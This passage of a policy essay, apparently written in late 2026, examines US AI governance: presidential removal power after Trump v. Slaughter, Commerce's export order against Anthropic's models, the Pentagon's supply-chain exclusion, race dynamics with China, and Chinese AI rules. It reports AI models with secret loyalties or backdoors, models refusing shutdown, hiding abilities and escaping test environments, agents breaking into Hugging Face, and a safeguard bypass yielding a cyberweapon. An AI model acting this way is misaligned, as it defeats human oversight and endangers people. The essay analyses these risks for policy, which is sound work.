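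Executive orders have the advantage that a president can correct a bad rule quickly, and new evidence can justify a change of course. But the turn to self-policing came after the break-in at Hugging Face, which was evidence for more outside scrutiny. A developer watching this would have good reason to delay spending money to comply with any federal policy that Congress had not written into law.

### The president's power to fire regulators

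A statute lasts longer, but somebody has to enforce it. For most of a century, Congress tried to keep some enforcers independent of the president by barring their removal without cause and seating them on bipartisan commissions. The classic example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and unfair business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

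In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming that either had done any of those things. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held that the FTC's removal protection violates the Constitution and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

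Chief Justice John Roberts defends the president's power to remove officers as a matter of accountability. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs officers to help him use it. If he cannot remove them, they use his power without answering to him, and voters cannot tell whom to blame for what the officers do. The Court also doubted that independent agencies had ever been above politics, since officials the president cannot fire often become more obedient to Congress.

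Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* gives an example of the harm an agency can do when no elected official controls it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years over an alleged product hazard. The administrative judge sided with the company. The commission eventually dropped the matter, but first it vacated the judge's ruling so that other companies could not cite it. A regulator that could block AI models could do much more damage, so its supporters should want it to answer to somebody.

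Roberts's argument is weakest where it relies on voters to hold the president to account. Elections decide many issues at once, as Stigler pointed out about oil quotas, and few people will choose a president based on how he manages an AI regulator. A president in his second term also cannot run again.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she argued that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials and that early politicians and judges disagreed about removal far more than the majority admitted. Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She predicted "chaos" while courts work out who else has lost protection. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia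 Inquirer (2026) that parts of the majority opinion were "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. In *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between administrations.

The ruling already matters for AI. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents and sue, so companies can't decline to take part. But its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Trump can now dismiss any commissioner whose choice of targets he dislikes. There is no public evidence that Trump has interfered in this inquiry.

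The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, kept its protection. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued on the same day as *Slaughter*. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the law entitled Cook to notice and a chance to respond before she could be removed. The ruling was interim, so Trump may try again with a proper process, and lower courts have yet to decide whether the allegations are sufficient cause to remove her.

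Roberts justified the exception by saying that the Federal Reserve follows a tradition that goes back to the first national banks. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. People who want an AI regulator could fairly ask the same question, but an argument from tradition is little help to an agency that does not exist yet.

### Could Congress still create an independent AI regulator?

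Congress probably could not create an AI regulator that is independent of the president and has the powers most of its supporters want. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Supreme Court treats issuing binding rules about private conduct, deciding cases in-house and suing on behalf of the United States as executive power. A regulator able to fine a developer or block its model would almost certainly do at least one of these, so the president could fire its leaders at will even if the statute said otherwise.

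Congress can still make such an agency harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service lists options including Senate confirmation, detailed procedures, a quorum and a supermajority vote. On a commission split between the parties, a president who wanted to block a critic's model would need at least one vote from the other party under a supermajority rule. Congress would have to require a supermajority of all seats, including empty ones, because otherwise the president could fire the members who disagreed and let the rest vote.

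These rules guard much better against abuse than against inaction. A president who wanted the agency to do nothing could leave it without a quorum by firing enough commissioners or never nominating them, and the resulting gridlock would look much like deregulation.

Another approach would separate finding facts from acting on them. Gibson Dunn notes that the Court left open whether its rule reaches agencies in the legislative branch. Congress could put a testing body there, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes on its behalf. The body could examine models and publish its findings but not punish anyone, which is the role Bovens gives an audit office. If America's testing centre had been in the legislative branch, the administration would also have found it harder to remove Collin Burns from it.

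Congress could also require a federal judge to approve, within a few days, any order stopping a model. Federal judges have life tenure, and the president cannot remove them. The judge could ask for evidence and check whether the government was treating rival companies alike. A judge's review would not help if the regulator never asked for an order, so Congress might also let state attorneys general sue to enforce some of the duties.

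### The June letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Commerce withdrew the letter on 30 June.

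The government never published the letter, so lawyers must infer its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public notice or comment. It had used such letters for chip sales, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

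Export law fits model weights, a technology that someone could copy and carry abroad, better than it fits ordinary use of Claude. Ordinary users never receive the weights. They send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners using American software this way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it. The government could reply that an answer is controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

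The two sides disagreed about this. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the partner had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor weaknesses. It said the government already knew about them and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them.

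If Sacks was right, officials learned of a serious danger, asked the company to deal with it and acted when it did not, which is roughly what supporters of stop power have in mind. If Anthropic was right, the government singled out a company it was already fighting in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, did not help the government's case when he celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. But some federal agencies were working with Anthropic on Mythos that spring, and officials bent on revenge would hardly have given up after 18 days. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the letter or the test results.

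Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. It could appeal within the Commerce Department, but the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the law that ordinarily lets courts review agency decisions. A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, though judges tend to defer to the government on national security. By the time a court heard such a claim, a competitor could have taken many of Anthropic's customers.

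So the US government already has a crude way to stop an American model if its developer can't separate foreign users from American ones. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, argues that Congress should replace this power with real standards and a defined process. Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for a similar system, in which the government could block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

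### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, left much better evidence because the company sued and the government had to give its reasons. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

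American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit.

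In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the government and everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

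Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Agencies obeyed within days, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent. This was four months before *Slaughter*, so their formal independence made little difference even then. But their compliance is only weak evidence of how they would behave on questions closer to their purpose, because choosing software is a much smaller matter than regulating a power station.

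### The government's case

The Pentagon bases its argument on civilian control of the armed forces. Voters elect the commander-in-chief, Congress and the courts set the legal limits, and a software supplier has no place in that chain. The Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses. In remarks carried by the radio station WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to build weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic wanted to set its own limits where elected officials had already set them.

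There was also a practical worry, because a commander can't plan around a supplier that may change its mind in the middle of a battle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the military would need to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its lines. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. In his memorandum, Michael added that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

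Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a moderate version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, and that judges can still review what officials do in the name of "national security". But he thinks the military must be able to demand certainty from the supplier of a system it depends on. That is hard to disagree with as a rule for buying software.

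### What the courts made of it

Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. But she found that the wider punishment violated the First Amendment, because officials imposed it in retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment, because they gave the company no hearing first.

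The government's own conduct hurt its case. Its only explanation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left it relying on a loss of trust in Anthropic, which Michael's memorandum had attributed partly to the company's hostility "through the press".

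According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic also could not have sabotaged the model in the way Michael feared. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see users' questions. The military and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. The government offered no reason to think that this model carried a hidden flaw into service, though Lin's order does not show that a model never could.

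The Pentagon had invoked two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026). On 25 September a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled against the company two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the panel considered the same facts and record as Lin but applied a statute that defines risk more broadly.

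| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Judge Lin in Northern California | D.C. Circuit panel |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, even without hostile intent |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect of skipping required procedures | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
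| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the panel's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. They thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never changed the model again. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

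The majority reads the statute broadly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". Every software company does that to its own product. Anthropic therefore argues that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now covers every government contractor. The majority's reasoning on procedure is also worrying, because it excused the Pentagon's failure to hear Anthropic first on the ground that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind, which any official who had decided in advance could claim.

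The courts reached conflicting findings on motive, but they were reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only an order excluding Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a believable reason for that order. It is a poor explanation for Trump's ban across all agencies, or for telling a company that supplies the army with boots that it may not buy Claude for its accountants. Even the government's lawyers abandoned the restriction on contractors, assuring the court that they could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The exclusion from military contracts may prove lawful, but the other measures look like punishment.

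Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

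Anthropic also had unusually broad support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, also signed one. OpenAI itself had announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. Competitors can see from that deal what they may gain when a rival falls out with the president, though it is not evidence of a political reward, because the military needed a replacement.

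Both episodes bear on whether Congress should create a stop power. The officials who targeted Anthropic used export and government purchasing laws, with no AI regulator involved, so refusing to create a regulator would leave those powers in place. But the episodes also show the risk of giving the same officials a broader power with few conditions. Anthropic got its first court order against the Pentagon on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post. The export letter lasted 18 days. A company worth less than Anthropic might not survive the wait, and it might decide that criticising the government was too risky.

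### Are the other checks holding?

If the president controls the regulators, protection against abuse depends on courts, Congress and elections. The best-known attempt to measure the strength of such checks is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. It asks thousands of scholars to score countries on detailed questions, such as whether the government complies with court rulings it dislikes. A statistical model then adjusts for some scholars scoring more harshly than others. V-Dem combines the answers into an index of liberal democracy, which covers limits on the executive as well as fair elections.

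V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. It still classes the country as an electoral democracy, meaning elections are real but the constraints on the winners have weakened.

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng are the best-known critics of relying on such scores. Their *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) examined more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that scholars who read alarming news about democracy might have begun scoring countries more strictly. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern leaders often weaken institutions in ways that election results miss. That is a fair reply, and this subtler damage matters more for AI policy, because a government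 can hold honest elections and still use a procurement law against a critic.

The report covers events only up to the end of 2025, so it includes neither *Slaughter* nor the Anthropic cases. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Supreme Court gave the president far more control over regulators but stopped him from firing Cook, and Lin ruled against him on a national security matter. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, will soon be able to demand documents. These checks mostly work after the event and work best for people who can afford to sue.

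### When the government and the developer agree

It could be worse for the government and a developer to be on the same side than for the government to punish the developer. A president and a company head who both wanted to escape control would have no reason to question each other, and good reason to hide what they were doing from Congress, the courts and the public.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, examines how this could happen. It begins with an old protection against tyranny. Seizing power takes the cooperation of many people, and a coup can fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to carry out orders. Advanced AI could do much of their work without refusing.

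Forethought's researchers describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which would remain when the army or a ministry adopted the model. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for planning, hacking or persuasion. A government and a developer acting together could do all three, because between them they control the institutions and the models' training. To prevent this, the researchers recommend rules against AI systems helping anyone seize power, audits that look for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest models.

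Nobody can do this yet, because the models of December 2026 can't hold a street or guard a prison. An army that relied on agents as erratic as last summer's to carry out its orders would mainly endanger itself. The researchers are writing about much more capable systems, so their argument depends on the same forecasts as the case for a treaty.

Critics can also say that a plot on this scale would leak. The Pentagon dispute supports them, since a developer publicly refused the government and employees of its rivals backed it in court. But that protection weakens as AI takes over more of a developer's work, because fewer employees need to know what a model has learned.

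It is unclear whether anyone could build a model with a reliable secret loyalty. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model deliberately trained to misbehave on a particular cue could keep doing so after standard safety training. Their cues were simple, such as a change in the year the model was given. A model that schemed on someone's behalf for months without being detected would be much harder to build. Still, the behavior they demonstrated is close to the hidden backdoor that Michael warned about. He had no evidence of one in Claude, but the general risk applies to every supplier, and to a model loyal to the president as much as to one loyal to a chief executive.

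Forethought's remedies have drawbacks too. Sharing the strongest models with more bodies gives more people a chance to steal or misuse them. Training models to refuse some orders could bring a supplier into conflict with the Pentagon, because the D.C. Circuit's majority has accepted that a model's training can make it a supply chain risk. A model that refused only illegal orders would, in principle, satisfy a customer who asked for "all lawful uses". But somebody has to decide what is lawful, and if the model deferred to the government's lawyers, it would not protect against a president who can fire them.

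## Does competition with China leave room for binding rules?

Competition with China gives Trump a reason to avoid AI rules that is separate from domestic politics. In September he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would alert each other to serious AI incidents. But Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Politicians who are much harder on the industry talk about China in the same way. "Losing this race is not an option," Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

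The race argument has four premises:

1. Binding rules slow developers down.
2. The delay would cost the United States its lead.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks that the rules reduce.
4. China will not bind its own developers.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If a rule delays developers by only a few days, for example, it hardly matters what China does. And if China adopted an equally burdensome rule, the lead would stay about the same.

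### What a race does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of the problem, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

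A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so if μ is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is shortest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it also takes an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is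 more than 1, the team takes every precaution.

The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster: teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

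Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this information lack those reasons. This is awkward for AI policy, because much of the work of holding developers to account is finding out what they can do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make trust, and therefore agreements, harder to build.

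The percentages follow from the assumptions and are no guide to the real chance of a disaster. More importantly for the race argument, the equations also imply that the teams gain nothing by giving up safety. In all three versions the most capable team wins, just as it would have if everyone had taken full precautions.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised a fair objection in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper. Precautions may help a developer build something that works. If so, the trade-off between safety and speed is smaller than the model assumes. Events at OpenAI over the summer give this some support. The company missed several warnings about its agents, and after the break-in at Hugging Face it had to stop some of its training. Readers also suggested adding a government regulator to the model, which has none. A regulator that could hold every team to the same safety level would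 remove the problem, but no regulator has authority over both American and Chinese developers.

### Two governments and one rule

A simpler game is closer to the choice Washington faces. Two governments each decide whether to keep a safety rule for their developers or drop it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If only one drops it, that country pulls ahead and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both drop it, neither gains on the other and each gets 1. If one or both drop it, there is also a chance p of a disaster in which each country loses 10, so each loses 10p on average. The numbers are made up to show how the choice changes as p rises.

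| One government's payoff | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It keeps the rule | 3 | −10p |
| It drops the rule | 4 − 10p | 1 − 10p |

When p = 0, each government does better by dropping its rule, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its rule, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. Both governments therefore drop the rule and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by keeping it. The race argument describes this situation, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's version of the argument puts p close to zero. In September he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the United States had to beat China and that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

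When p is above 0.1, a government does best by keeping its rule if its rival keeps its own. At p = 0.2, for example, it gets 3 by keeping the rule and 2 by dropping it. Each government then needs only confidence that the other will keep its rule, not a treaty or goodwill. But mutual dropping is also stable, because a government whose rival has dropped its rule gains one point by dropping its own, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.2, the two governments could be stuck at −1 each.

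The decision then depends on q, the probability that the rival keeps its rule. A government does better to keep its own rule when q is greater than 1/(10p). If the chance of disaster, p, is 12%, the government would have to be 83% sure that the rival will comply, but if p is 25%, being 40% sure is enough. So people who think the danger is great should be willing to go first on fairly weak evidence about China, while those who think it is small should want near certainty. This explains much of the disagreement between those who would start with a federal law and those who would wait for a treaty.

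The game also assumes that a second reckless country adds nothing to the danger. If each country that drops its rule instead adds its own chance p of disaster, a government should keep its rule whenever p is above 0.1, whatever its rival does. The better assumption depends on the harm. American rules would have reduced the risk of last summer's break-ins even if China did nothing, because most of the agents belonged to American companies. Those rules would protect much less against a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou.

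### How much of the lead a rule would use up

Most of the American duties enacted so far require staff time but don't delay a model's release. Under California's SB 53, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline applies after an incident. Europe's testing duties could take longer, but developers already run many of the same tests for their own purposes.

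A rule that could stop work would delay developers more, and the stoppages of 2026 give a rough idea of how much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The table compares two real interruptions and two hypothetical ones with that average.

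| Interruption | Length | Share of a seven-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's pause in some training, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 7% |
| The Commerce Department's order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, June 2026 | 18 days | 8% |
| A compulsory 30-day review before release (hypothetical) | 30 days | 14% |
| A six-month ban on frontier training (hypothetical) | 6 months | 86% |

These shares overstate the loss in the first three cases. OpenAI stopped only part of its training, Anthropic's researchers could keep working while customers could not use the models, and a company can develop its next model while a regulator reviews the last one.

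A lasting slowdown also threatens the American lead more than a one-off delay does. If every American model came out 30 days late, the lead would shrink by 30 days and then hold steady. If rules made American developers permanently 10% slower while Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month lead would last almost six years. If the rules halved American developers' speed, it would last 14 months. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against reporting, monitoring and short reviews, and a much stronger one against a long halt by one country.

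Epoch's estimate is almost a year old and leaves out models that neither side has released. If AI is now speeding up AI research, as METR concluded it is at Anthropic, a one-month lead may also matter more than it used to, and a developer that falls behind at the wrong moment might not catch up. However, Chinese developers learn from American models and papers, so an American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat too.

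The lead in hardware looks more durable. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that practitioners at China's main AI conference, held in Shanghai in July, told him Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese companies therefore still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. Graylin cites congressional projections that China will be able to make an equivalent of Nvidia's H200, already an older chip, in 2028.

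### Is second place worse than an accident?

The third premise depends on comparing two harms that are hard to measure. Powerful models can find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, so a government has good reason to worry about being behind. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* in The Straits Times. An American official would probably say the same if China had the stronger models.

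Caution can also make American developers less competitive without slowing them down. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful for the work. A rule that made American models refuse more requests could lead other defenders to switch to Chinese models too.

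Whether competition with China leaves room for a binding rule depends on the rule. Security standards for test environments and model weights protect the US lead, since a rival can catch up by stealing a model. Incident reporting reduces the lead only slightly and informs the government of dangers to its own networks. The argument against binding rules is most plausible for those that would give up much of the lead to avoid a small risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has more to lose from a slowdown than most people, said, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," as quoted in PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

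### Anthropic's conditional pause

Rivalry has already weakened one voluntary rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous models. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

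Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This matches the worst outcome in the two-government game, since Anthropic would keep the rule while its rivals dropped it, and everyone would still be exposed to the disaster. Anthropic would also lose its influence over how the most capable models are built. The new version put more weight on published plans and risk reports, which a company can keep producing without falling behind.

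Anthropic no longer promises to pause in a close race, a change Transformer covered under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". The case against the change is that a close race is when a pause matters most. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is. A pledge to stop gives rivals evidence of how likely the company is to hold back, so making the pledge conditional gives them less reason to hold back themselves.

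Anthropic has since behaved better than its critics might have expected. It made its pauses in August without claiming to have a commanding lead. But pausing is at the company's discretion, so it could also choose not to.

Anthropic's closest competitors are American, which is a problem for the race argument. A federal law would bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike. It would not remove the pressure from China, but the seven-month lead over China is much larger than any lead these companies have over each other. Much of the pressure that companies describe as a race therefore comes from domestic rivals, and Congress could relieve it without China's agreement.

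### What China requires of its own developers

The fourth premise is wrong if it means that China doesn't regulate its AI companies. *China AI Note* (Duan, 2026) lists laws in force on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, along with binding measures on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A Chinese developer therefore needs more permission to release such a chatbot than an American one does. A newer regulation on AI companions requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

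These rules mostly concern what the models output and who receives it, which is not what Americans who want binding rules in China have in mind. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Officials pay comparatively little attention to chemical or biological misuse. The companies hardly consider loss of control at all and treat safety as compliance with the state's rules, which they already find burdensome. A newsletter from Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites research that found political requirements are increasingly built into the technical standards for generative AI.

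Beijing has been writing about loss of control over AI since 2024, though mainly in non-binding documents. A framework issued that September said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a principle of preventing this. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued the latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). This edition describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, and break out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself. Yet it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and on catastrophic risks it proposes only to study guidelines that could win general agreement.

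China may be moving towards firmer duties for agents. In May, the internet regulator and two ministries issued a policy telling developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard's edit of the same Reuters report. Brian Tse, the head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. It is not yet clear how strict the standard will be. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies.

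The article on AI that China added to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 created no new binding obligations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Beijing has also rejected the idea of slowing down. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. Two days later the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was more conciliatory the next day, when Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI "from getting out of control". Senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not asked for a slowdown either.

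This is good evidence that China won't join a slowdown proposed by American companies, but weaker evidence about what it would do if the terms were equal. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on technology exports to China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. A Chinese official could reasonably read his proposal as a request to stay behind.

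American rules might also influence Chinese ones. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong page, includes the argument that American leaders won't take China's talk of safety seriously while leading Chinese developers have worse safety practices than even xAI. It suggests that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 might help bring the United States back to negotiations. By the same reasoning, Chinese officials have little reason to believe warnings about catastrophe from an American government that has passed no federal law against it.

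### The test of the chip trade

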